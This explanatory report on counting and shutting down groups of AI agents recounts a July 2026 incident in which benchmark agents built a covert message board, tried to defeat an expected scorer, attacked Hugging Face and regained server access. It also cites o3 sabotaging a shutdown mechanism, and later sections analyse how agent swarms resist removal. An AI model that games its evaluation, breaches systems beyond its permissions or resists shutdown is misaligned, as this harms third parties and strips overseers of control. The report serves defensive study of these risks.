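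One kind of virtual entity is the virtual instance, which is one model running on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. Another is the thread, which can continue when the service switches to another model. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a blog essay from 2025, quotes Chalmers's definition of a thread as a series of instances in which each receives the conversational history of the one before as its context. Chalmers prefers threads because a change of model in mid-conversation doesn't seem to remove whoever the user was talking to.

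The definition quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) lets an instance have two successors. When Claude Code forks a conversation, both branches inherit the same history, and the successor relation does not distinguish either one as the original.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance. They would count two minds in a conversation that changed models, because the new model has to build its own cache, which replaces all of the old model's plans and beliefs. Some models send each token through a different selection of their weights, and the blog essay concludes from this that a thread, if it exists at all, may last no longer than one token. Beckmann and Butlin point out that this routing affects only part of the computation, since all the tokens share the same attention layers. Their point doesn't apply to the essay's more extreme case, in which two separate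 models alternate tokens. The essay predicts that the text would still be coherent, but its author hadn't tried it.

These philosophers mostly want to know where a mind might be, but users manage without an answer. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) observes that people feel able to recognise Claude from its behaviour without knowing what a model or an instance is. They recognise a character, and because thousands of instances can show the same character at once, people can't tell from recognising it how many agents there are.

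Anyone who has to stop a system needs a count of the AIs in it. Suppose the coding assistant and its five reviewers all start on model A. Halfway through, the service moves the assistant's conversation to model B. Later the security reviewer crashes, and the assistant replaces it with a new one that has none of its history. The table counts the AIs that took part at any point in the job.

| What counts as one AI | Number | What "shut it down" means |
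|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | 2 | Stop every copy of the model, including other customers' |
| An instance | 8 | End one run |
| A conversation (thread) | 7 | End the run and prevent anything from resuming its transcript |
| A role | 6 | Stop the occupant and prevent a replacement |
| The coordinated group | 1 | Stop all the members and whatever would restart them |

The most useful way to count agents depends on the source of the trouble. If the security reviewer has misread a file, ending that instance may be enough. If the error is in a plan that every new reviewer reads, each new instance in that role will repeat it. If training caused the fault, every copy of the model will have it, in this team and elsewhere. Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single correct way to count.

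Lawyers face the same difficulty when they have to decide who did something. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a Claude agent that starts 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. The Claudes and models from other companies end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The Claudes could be counted as one agent or 18, and some of the other agents no longer exist by the time investigators arrive. Arbel and colleagues would count any collection of parts that pursues a reasonably coherent set of goals as one agent, but they concede that such sets are hard to find in a swarm.

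The count also affects what a developer can offer an AI for accepting shutdown. A promise to preserve the weights benefits an agent only if the preserved copy shares its goals. An agent whose goal is to finish a project itself would gain nothing from the promise. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the prompt added that the machine held the model's only copy, resistance increased in every model that had already shown some. Arbel and colleagues suggest that some models care about their copies as well as themselves. But the added wording also makes shutdown sound more serious, which alone might have changed the models' behaviour.

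One proposed remedy is the A-corp, a legal entity that humans would own and AIs would run. An act would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate, so a court wouldn't need to tell the AI instances apart. Its proponents expect the managing agents to share the certificate only with agents that have the same goals, since by making a mistake they could lose the A-corp's money and computing power. This prediction about incentives assumes that agents can tell which other agents share their goals.

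### Alike without messages

Copies of one model can act alike without communicating. In Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose matching branch names, which Anthropic attributes to a general lack of variety. Two agents differ only in their model, context and scaffolding, so when all three are similar, the agents tend to do the same thing, even with a huge range of options. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to make something impressive, more than half of the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could have talked to each other, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

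This can be much worse than wasteful. In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Ten such programs would send that many requests in a little over two hours. Checking so often was a sensible way for an agent to get ahead of slower rivals, but its rivals were all just as fast. The simultaneous betrayals in the prisoner's dilemma similarly lowered everyone's score.

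A simple model shows when this sameness helps. Suppose 30 copies each have to pick one of 30 time slots without communicating. If they need to meet, identical behaviour is ideal, because they all pick slot 1. If they need to avoid each other, it is the worst possible behaviour. Even choosing at random would be better and would fill, on average,

$$30\left(1-\left(\tfrac{29}{30}\right)^{30}\right) \approx 19$$

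of the slots. An orchestrator could fill all 30 by assigning them. So could a small difference in context. If each copy's instructions include its own number and the rule "take the slot with your number", the copies divide the slots perfectly without an orchestrator or a single message.

Using different models may help less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which Reid and colleagues cite, evaluated more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose their wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time.

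### The weights as a hidden centre

If copies can divide work or ruin a queue without communicating, the weights start to look like a centre of control that a map of messages would not show. The best evidence is how broadly a change to the weights can affect behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then also gave violent recommendations and deceptive advice on unrelated subjects. Later studies traced such effects to directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as "evil", and shifting a model along one of these directions changes its behaviour in almost every context. Someone who changes the weights can therefore change every copy that runs on them, more thoroughly than any orchestrator could.

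But agents can behave alike without being directed. If one of the 18 agents had chosen another branch name, the other 17 would presumably have made the same choice as before, whereas workers that follow an orchestrator change what they do when its orders change. The job queue is further evidence against a hidden controller. The flood of requests happened because nothing made the agents take turns, which a process in control of them all could have done.

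The weights also contain no information about new events, such as the queue filling up or a defender arriving. They determine how a copy will react to whatever it reads. The rule about numbered slots works only because somebody foresaw the problem and wrote a rule for it. If a slot disappeared halfway through, the copies would need another prepared rule, communication or an orchestrator.

Copies of the same model can also behave differently when their contexts differ. Twelve of the 30 agents did not choose the popular name, although all 30 started at the same time on the same model. The three instances that sabotaged each other over programming languages also had identical weights. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test groups did, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the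 same situation.

The weights are therefore still only a common cause of the copies' similar behavior, though a powerful one. A defender has no commander to remove, but can use the similarity, since an input that stops one copy may well stop others.

### Subagents that outlive their orchestrator

Stopping an orchestrator can leave its subagents running, just as a background test can keep running after the agent that launched it stops. In both cases, the operating system treats a program and the programs it starts as separate processes, and ending the parent doesn't automatically end its children. Subagents that run inside the orchestrator's process stop with it, but those in separate processes keep running unless something stops them too.

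In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that tests an agent had started under Linux on a Windows computer kept running after the editor closed, and could occupy several processor cores for days. A reply on Cursor's forum calls this a known bug. The system's first process adopts the leftover programs, which then run indefinitely.

Unlike a leftover test, a leftover subagent may go on choosing actions. *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* (2026) reports that subagents stayed alive in Cursor's built-in terminal. The reply suggests that the fault may lie in how the terminal manages processes rather than in the program that runs the agents. SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends (Linux)* reposts a similar complaint from Claude Code's bug tracker, in which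 subagents kept running after crashes, timeouts and even normal exits. The post's explanation is unreliable because it attributes the problem to the configuration of a different product. None of these reports shows how common the problem is.

Sometimes agents are meant to keep running after the user leaves. Anthropic's *agent view* describes a screen for managing many Claude Code sessions, all of which continue when the screen is closed. According to *Claude Code Agent View*, a set of personal notes, a separate supervisor process hosts these sessions. They stop when the computer reboots, but can restart where they left off. A user who closes the window, or even restarts the machine, may therefore wrongly believe the work is over.

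Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises a risk-management profile from the University of California, Berkeley, for treating shutdown as the end of a single entity. By the time an operator acts, an agent may have delegated tasks, distributed access keys and started parallel work, and the article warns that "Killing the parent does not recall the children." It recommends several layers of control, including limits on agents' actions before a shutdown is needed and quarantine afterwards. These come from the author's own catalogue of 48 controls, and the article reports no tests of them.

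Reid and colleagues call subagents left running after a shutdown "unauthorised sub-agent instances" and propose three measures. With recursive shutdown, an orchestrator that receives a stop signal passes it to its subagents, which pass it to theirs. Time limits make every agent stop after a set period. Caps on the number of agents and the resources they use limit the damage that any agents still running can do.

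Recursive shutdown can fail when it is most needed, because an orchestrator that has crashed can't pass on the signal to stop. The signal can also get lost. Suppose an orchestrator has five subagents, each of which has four of its own, and each message has a 95% chance of arriving. On average, the signal reaches 95% of the first layer but only about 90% of the second, so 2.2 of the 25 subagents keep running. A thirty-minute time limit would stop those too, provided that the agents can't extend it themselves, but it would also cut off legitimate work that takes longer, as a short lease on a task can.

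An operator needs to know that surviving copies exist in order to find them. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identifier for each instance, because a label for the model or the type of agent can't distinguish one copy from another. They also want permission changes to interrupt work in progress, since an agent whose authority was checked only at the start could continue after losing it.

Credentials need managing as well as processes, because a credential can outlast the agents that use it. The database credential that the first planner handed out would still work after every agent in the repair team had stopped, until it expired or somebody cancelled it. If several agents share a credential, cancelling it to stop one that is still running would stop the others too, which is a reason to give each agent its own narrow permissions.

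## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: did the agents have a leader?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents found a way to write to one another. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and no designer had given them an orchestrator. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

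The fullest account of who directed whom is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They used a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, covers a longer period.

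### A request for ideas

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so the agents that went looking for help were mostly stuck.

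OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of those in the attack ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had no channel for messaging each other, but they all installed software from the same internal server, and some noticed they could leave text there for others to read.

At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841, after its impossible task, posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 apparently didn't realise that it had started this, and its reasoning describes many agents discovering messaging at once. Other agents had opened a different board on the same server about five hours earlier, but far fewer used it.

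About ten hours after the first post, a second agent with the same task found the board. The investigators call it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted part of its name. It had much more of its computing budget left and asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes. PHASEONE10841 posted a compressed file of findings and unfinished projects. This handover also included what the agents had already ruled out, whereas the invented planner in the previous section left its successors only a list of steps.

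### Hundreds of assignments

By then the agents could work out the flag for any task, but they believed they couldn't use it. They had concluded from the paper introducing ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, but the board's largest projects over the next two days were attempts to get past the one the agents expected.

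PHASEONE[big] began dividing this work. It wrote in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to named agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20% of all assignments on the board on 9 July, about 5% by 11 July, and about 10% over its active periods as a whole. They call these figures uncertain because they had to compare two different ways of identifying an assignment.

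Even on 9 July, about four in five assignments came from agents other than PHASEONE[big]. But its work reached more agents than it assigned directly, since those agents often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

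Some projects needed agents to run experiments that could ruin their chances on their own tasks. PHASEONE[big] appointed agents with plenty of budget as recruiters to find volunteers whose budgets had nearly run out. One volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer's own score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others.

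Many agents were already working on these projects when PHASEONE[big] arrived, so its assignments may not have changed what they did. Two cases give conflicting evidence on this. In the first, an agent called 49903 had proposed a way to learn more about the scorer, and several agents tried it on 9 July. Interest then faded until PHASEONE[big] appointed a series of owners for the project and told them to recruit. Early on 11 July, one of the recruits obtained part of the information, with help from at least half a dozen other agents.

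In the second case, the agents tried to find out why their machines sometimes reset without warning. PHASEONE[big] put an agent called US58 in charge, but US58 made little progress. Another agent, NEWSIG, eventually built a working system to monitor the resets, and the investigators don't mention anyone assigning it this work. PHASEONE[big] seems to have revived the first project, but the second advanced without its help.

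### New coordinators for the attack

PHASEONE[big] was not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. The search for a way in began on 9 July, when PHASEONE10841 asked on the board whether anyone had login credentials for the site. The next day an agent called 38148c found some, apparently on the orders of another agent, MARB051. Early on 11 July, 38148c extracted data from a Hugging Face server. MARB051 then dropped its own project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work.

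At about 16:00 that day, an agent called JAN183411 broke further into the company's systems. JAN183411 and another agent, LILY, were among those that began assigning other agents to separate "lanes" of the attack.

Many of the agents joined before those two took charge. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour, around 8:00 to 9:00 UTC. An agent could have several reasons.

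| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| A direct assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, three quarters of these agents gave no sign that anyone had told them to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Posting the discovery where they could all read it seems to have been enough to get most of them to join.

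PHASEONE[big] did send some assignments once the attack was under way. It hoped Hugging Face's servers were connected to the programs in its own test, but the agents it sent to check found no connection, and it appears to have lost interest.

### Holds, vetoes and signatures

The agents also had conventions to avoid interfering with each other's work. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to object to a proposal, and an "owner" was responsible for a file or project. Nothing on the board enforced these conventions, and one agent complained that many others were ignoring a hold.

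Sometimes they worked well. One team had a shared file that only its owner, agent B, was supposed to replace. The file disappeared and B stopped answering. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what an earlier agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D for taking over and, it seems, left the file to D. The countdown served the same purpose as an expiring lease, but also gave B or anyone else a chance to object.

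A veto also stopped one agent from emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. The agent had asked the board for consent, and 38148c refused because it considered the email social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). This was the same agent whose discovery had set off the attack.

In another case, an agent proposed a riskier step and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it. It allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply, received none, and went ahead. Agents read the board between other steps, so few could have seen the proposal in time, and in practice the proposer decided alone despite offering a veto.

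Anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had used another agent's name by mistake and triggered an unwanted action. CDA23, an important coordinator that day, then announced that future go-aheads would need a cryptographic signature. It published a key that others could use to check that its signed messages all came from the same source. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed a total of 429 messages.

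A signature shows who sent an order, but it doesn't give the sender the authority to issue it. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Still, the use of signatures suggests that some agents expected others to follow orders, because a forged approval is dangerous only if an agent acts on it.

### Looking for the centre

Several agents were central in that they gave orders, sometimes at the same time. PHASEONE[big] came closest to running the board on 9 and 10 July, but other agents made most of the assignments, and the attack began without it. Veto power was spread even more widely, since any agent could post a veto and no single agent's approval was required for everything.

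The board was the central place where the agents shared information. OpenAI estimates that it carried at least 95% of their unsanctioned communication through the server. A few agents also shared files elsewhere, including on Hugging Face. The agents also depended on the server, because the board existed only as text stored on it, but neither the board nor the server controlled what they did.

What the agents had in common explains much of what looks like discipline. Most of them had the same weights, a similar impossible task and the same mistaken belief about the scorer, though the board also spread that belief to newcomers. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because they shared a model and a problem. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents. In some training runs, agents had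 collaborated through improvised channels, and the training had reinforced this.

No single process determined what the rest did, so the agents formed a diffuse system. It had leaders, but each led only some of the agents for some of the time.

### The exits of 12 July

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Their AI analysis identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all eleven were gone by early that morning. Activity then fell sharply.

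This resembles a removal test, but many ordinary agents disappeared along with the coordinators. Suppose 700 agents each post two messages an hour and 500 of them stop, including every coordinator. Traffic falls from 1,400 messages an hour to 400, even if each remaining agent works as before. To isolate the effect of losing the coordinators, we would need to know how much each remaining agent did before and after, which Wijk and colleagues don't report. The agents had also found little in the attack that would help to fool the scorer, so those that remained had less reason to continue.

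The attack continued after all eleven coordinators had exited. OpenAI lists further intrusions throughout 12 July. At 00:50 on 13 July, more than 23 hours after the exits, agents were downloading Hugging Face's private source code. A little over two hours later, agents that were ready to break into OpenAI's own software server waited until they received a signal from other agents. By then, at least one agent, CDA23, was doing the coordinators' job. We can't tell how much losing the eleven slowed the attack.

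PHASEONE[big] declined more gradually. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% to 5% while traffic on the board rose to its peak on 11 July. The share fell partly because PHASEONE[big] became less active and partly because of the rise of other coordinators, so the board could evidently grow without it.

### The board that came back

The agents had already lost one message board. OpenAI dates its first message to 12 May, when an agent in training asked for a missing file. Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made the server unavailable. OpenAI took it offline the next day, and replacing it with a rebuilt server on 6 July erased all the messages. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the earliest agents in the investigators' data started at about 21:00. The first message on the new server appeared about 19 hours later, at 16:01 on 8 July.

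These were new instances that had never seen the old board and couldn't read it. OpenAI points out that the research model was trained while agents were using the earlier board. The model could therefore have learned the habit in training and kept it after the messages were gone. The impossible tasks and the shared server also remained, and either might have led some agents to the same idea without that training.

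OpenAI shut the server down because agents had gained administrator access to it, not to stop the agents talking. The leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet know about the board or understand its importance. They closed the routes that the agents had used to take over the server, but left open another way to write messages on it.

Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access, but the agents at OpenAI continued. A later wave rediscovered the board and adopted the signatures. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access.

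An alert that day finally led OpenAI to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC. It had blocked all new runs by 20 July, when it also disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. It later removed the server from the research environment. By 23 July it had shut down the research model's known workloads and secured the weights, but on 29 July it found another version of the model still running.

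None of these measures targeted a leader. Stopping the runs ended the activity, and the block on new runs prevented a repeat of 8 July, when new agents rebuilt the board. OpenAI made the other changes so soon afterwards that we can't tell whether closing the board or removing the server would have been enough on its own.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The account of what stopped the agents therefore comes only from OpenAI's report. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed details such as the size of the agents' budgets. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI withheld nothing else important to their conclusions.

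Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found its analysis unreliable and warned that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They had it search every transcript for team structures, but did not have time to read much of what it found.

Missing records can hide a leader entirely. On their first two visits, the investigators had at most about 285 transcripts, covering roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and they mistook "PHASEONE" for the name of a project stage. They did not learn that it was an agent until the third visit, when OpenAI gave them a nearly complete set. By then they could trace 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent or to a script an agent had written. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had altered, though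 the cases the investigators found were small tests.

They can therefore usually say who sent an order, but they have much less evidence of what the recipient would have done without it. Nobody could test this by changing one of PHASEONE[big]'s assignments in a copy of the system, because OpenAI had already deactivated the research model.

### A hive, a tribe or a workforce

In a hive, thousands of similar animals act together without a commander, and some die for the colony. The agents were also similar to one another, and some ended their own runs in experiments for the group. But they first worried about what they would lose. One agent with a very large budget hesitated to give up its chance of passing. It agreed only after others pressed it and it decided that its chance was probably worth little.

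The comparison to a tribe fits the agents' customs better. They appealed to promises, precedent and fairness, and they copied each other's habits. One agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody posted in it. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later. Others then copied it, and one mailbox eventually held 124 entries. Some agents shared discoveries that couldn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators saw no sign of free-riding. Unlike newcomers to a tribe, though, new agents didn't need time to earn a place, and many joined the attack soon after finding the board.

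The word "workforce" fits the assignments, owners, recruiters and handover notes, and it suits the projects under PHASEONE[big] best. But it suggests an employer, and no coordinator could dismiss an agent or withhold its pay. A large volunteer project may be a closer comparison, since its organisers have influence only as long as others choose to follow them. Volunteers can also change their minds, as Agent 49903 did. It had first proposed the risky experiment on the scorer and prepared its own version, but decided that the danger to its task was too great and deleted that version minutes before submitting.

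## Why removing the centre stops some systems and not others

The case for building a system without a centre goes back at least to 1964, when Baran asked how several hundred communications stations could stay in contact after an enemy attack. He judged a design by the percentage of stations that survived and could still reach the largest group of surviving stations. A star network scores badly because one hit on the central station cuts all the others off from one another.

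Baran simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations. If an attack destroys each station with probability one half, about half of them will be gone however good the links are, so he measured the additional loss from survivors that couldn't reach each other. With about three times the minimum number of links, this additional loss was negligible even under very heavy attack. Beyond a certain level of attack, however, the network rapidly broke into disconnected parts.

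The grid did well only because a message could take any path that still existed. When Baran gave each pair of stations three separate paths chosen in advance, even slightly unreliable stations or links caused a marked loss of communication. He therefore wanted each station to choose routes itself, based on recent traffic, which also meant that there was no central control point for the enemy to attack.

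An enemy might instead try to cut the network in two. Baran calculated that severing 32 links with a more than 90% chance of success would take 288 weapons, or nine per link, if each weapon had an even chance of destroying its target. Even then, almost half of the original stations could go on working together if they had a "hidden alternative command". This condition suggests that the people using the network still needed somebody in charge, even though it could route messages without a centre.

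### The argument for attacking a controller

A defender who tries to stop a harmful system of agents by shutting down its controller relies on four premises.

1. The system needs the controller to do its work.
2. The system can't replace the controller in time.
3. The defender can find the controller and reach it.
4. The parts that remain do no serious harm alone.

The attack works if all four conditions are true. They are true for the plain star of seven file-checking agents described earlier. The workers stop without the orchestrator, none of them can take over its role, it can be identified from the assignments it sends, and an idle worker does no harm.

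Each of these premises can fail in a diffuse system. Peers that claim files from a board work without a controller. Agents that have a leader may be able to elect another if it is removed. How quickly they must do so depends on the harm. A ten-minute stoppage could ruin a theft that has to finish before somebody changes a password, but it would hardly affect a search that runs for weeks.

A coordinator is harder to find if the role moves between agents. Suppose one of 1,200 agents is the coordinator and a defender can examine 20 agents a minute. If the role stays with one agent, the defender will find it within an hour. If the role passes to a random agent every ten minutes, the defender can examine only 200 agents before each move, which gives a one in six chance of finding the coordinator. After an hour, the chance of having missed it every time is still about one in three. These figures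 also assume that the defender recognises a coordinator on sight, but the investigators of the July incident at first mistook an important coordinator's name for the name of a project stage.

The remaining parts may also be dangerous on their own. Baran counted small groups of stations as ineffective once they lost contact with the largest group. That was a cautious assumption for designing a network that had to work as a whole, but it would be reckless to rely on it when trying to stop one, because five agents with a stolen password may do as much damage as five hundred. Shutting down an orchestrator can make matters worse if it was the only agent that could tell its subagents to stop.

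The argument fails if any one of its premises is false, but removing the controller may still help by slowing the system down or giving the defender a few minutes to do something else. How much it helps depends on how well the remaining parts can stay in contact and how fast the system replaces what it has lost.

### How much random loss a network can take

Percolation theory gives a formula for the point at which a network breaks up. A large group of nodes stays connected only if a node reached by following a link has, on average, at least one other link.

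A node's degree is the number of links it has. Nodes of high degree are at the end of many links, so someone following links reaches them more often than their numbers suggest. The average degree of a node reached in this way is

$$\kappa = \frac{\langle k^2\rangle}{\langle k\rangle},$$

the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree. One of those links is the one just followed, which leaves $\kappa-1$ ways onward. After the random removal of a fraction $p$ of the nodes, only $(1-p)(\kappa-1)$ of these still lead to a surviving node. The network breaks up when this number falls to one, which happens at

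$$p_c = 1-\frac{1}{\kappa-1}.$$

*Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2000) derives this result by assuming that the network is very large, that its nodes are linked at random, and that closed loops of links are rare enough to ignore.

The simplest case is the Erdős–Rényi network, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being linked. For this network, $\kappa$ is the mean degree plus one, so the threshold is one minus the reciprocal of the mean degree. The review *Network resilience* (2020) gives the same threshold. If 1,000 agents have about four links each, the network breaks up when it has lost 75% of its agents.

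The network of 1,000 agents becomes much weaker before it breaks up. When it loses 500 agents at random, about 400 of the 500 survivors can still reach one another. When it loses 700, the largest connected group contains only about 90 of the 300 survivors. Beyond 750 losses, only small fragments remain.

The formula doesn't apply to a star, because a star's links are not random. For a hub with 1,000 workers, it would give a threshold of 99.8%, but removing half of the nodes at random has about an even chance of removing the hub. A defender who knows where the hub is needs to remove only that node.

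### When the losses are not random

Many networks lie between the star and the random network, with a few nodes of very high degree and many of low degree. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, tested how such networks respond to deliberate attack.

They generated two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One was an Erdős–Rényi network. They grew the other one node at a time, with each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produces a scale-free network, in which the number of nodes falls off slowly as the number of links per node rises, so a few nodes become hubs.

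Removing 5% of the nodes at random left the average distance between nodes in the scale-free network unchanged, but removing the 5% with the most connections doubled it. The network broke into fragments when about 18% of its nodes had been removed this way. On a map of 6,209 of the networks that make up the internet, this happened at about 3%, and in a sample of 325,729 web pages, it happened at 6.7%.

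The percolation formula explains why random losses do so little damage. A few hubs raise the mean squared degree far more than the mean degree, so $\kappa$ becomes large. Cohen and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ for the internet as roughly the cube root of the number of nodes. With a million nodes, $\kappa$ is roughly 100 and the threshold is about 99%. However, the connected group that survives such losses is very sparse and may not be able to carry the old traffic.

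Living systems can have the same weakness. Albert and Barabási's later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, reports that networks of species break up after losing around 95% of their species at random, but after losing only about 20% when the best-connected species go first. Cohen, Erez and colleagues point out in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* that the damage starts before a network breaks up.

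One figure from the original experiment is doubtful. Albert and colleagues report that their Erdős–Rényi network fell apart after they removed about 28% of its nodes, whether at random or by degree. But the network's mean degree was four, so the formula gives 75% for random removal. The same reasoning gives about 36% when the highest-degree nodes are removed first, so the reported figure is much closer to what we should expect from an attack than from random failures.

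### Hubs at the edge

Critics doubted that the internet had an "Achilles' heel" of this kind. *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) compared several small networks whose nodes had the same list of degrees. In one, the hubs were in the middle and connected the rest of the network. In another, modelled on the backbone of a US academic network, the middle was a sparse mesh of routers with few links each. The hubs were at the edge, where each connected many users to the rest of the network, and removing one had only local effects.

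The second design, with its hubs at the edge, has engineering advantages. A router can process only so much traffic, so it can have many slow connections or a few fast ones. Long-distance links are expensive, which encourages engineers to combine traffic near the edge and send it across the country on a few fast lines. The second design could carry more than 100 times as much traffic as the one with its hubs in the middle.

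Another objection concerns what the nodes represent. Each node in the map that Albert and colleagues used was an entire network, such as an internet provider. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* describes such maps as showing business relationships. Physically attacking a large provider such as Sprintlink, the paper's example, as a single point is largely meaningless, and any serious test would have to include how providers reroute traffic when a connection fails.

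Both objections apply to maps of agents. An agent with forty subagents has a high degree, but if no other agent depends on it, its loss affects only those forty. A point labelled "research team" might be a dozen processes on different machines, with no single thing to switch off.

Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume (2009), in *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, repeated the comparison more thoroughly and found the basic results true but "much less striking than generally thought". Scale-free networks look more fragile under attack partly because the comparison counts the nodes removed, and removing a hub also removes all its links. Measured by the share of links lost, they were no more fragile than random networks. But removing the same number of links at random did not break the network, so it also matters which links are removed.

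They then tried an attack that needs very little information. It removes nodes at random but spares those with only one link, since these don't connect other nodes to each other. Simulated scale-free networks of 100,000 nodes broke down after losing between 6% and 29% of their nodes, depending on the kind of network. A defender might therefore do a lot of damage without ranking the nodes or finding the hubs.

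This doesn't work everywhere. Magnien and colleagues also tested a network of 159,541 users of a file-sharing system, who had exchanged files with more than 200 others on average. The network was so dense that it had few outermost nodes, and removing its best-connected users first was only slightly more effective than removing users at random. Agents that all message one another freely would probably form a network more like this one than like the internet.

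The list of degrees also leaves out how the nodes cluster. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* simulated attacks in which losing some nodes can overload others, and found that the degrees alone couldn't predict how well a network would withstand the attacks. That also depended on whether high-degree nodes were linked to each other and whether the network was divided into communities.

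### Replacing what has gone

In all these models, nothing the attacker removes is replaced. But agents can start other agents, and a system that replaces lost agents may survive an attack that would destroy a fixed network.

A standard model of growth with a ceiling, the logistic equation, shows what matters. Let $N$ be the number of running agents, $K$ the most that the available resources can support, and $r$ the rate at which each agent adds others while there is plenty of room. If a defender stops agents at a rate $a$, then

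$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right) - aN.$$

If $r$ is greater than $a$, the population settles at

$$N^* = K\left(1-\frac{a}{r}\right),$$

and otherwise it dies out. Suppose $K$ is 1,000 and each agent adds others at a rate of two an hour. If the defender stops agents at a rate of one an hour, so that an agent runs for an hour on average, 500 agents will remain. The defender has to stop 500 agents every hour just to keep the number there.

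| Removal rate per hour | Agents that remain | Agents stopped each hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 750 | 375 |
| 1.0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1.5 | 250 | 375 |
| 1.9 | 50 | 95 |
| 2.0 or more | 0 | 0 |

The number of agents stopped each hour is therefore a poor measure of success. A defender who speeds up from 1.0 to 1.9 has nearly won, but the number falls from 500 to 95, which could look like failure.

A single large strike achieves less than it seems to. If a defender cuts the 1,000 agents to 100 and then stops, the time they take to grow back to 900 is

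$$t = \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(\frac{900}{100}\times\frac{900}{100}\right) \approx 2.2 \text{ hours}.$$

If a strike leaves only ten agents, the system takes about 3.4 hours to recover, and if it leaves one, recovery takes about 4.6 hours. Each tenfold reduction in the number of surviving agents adds only a little more than an hour, but the system cannot recover if none survive.

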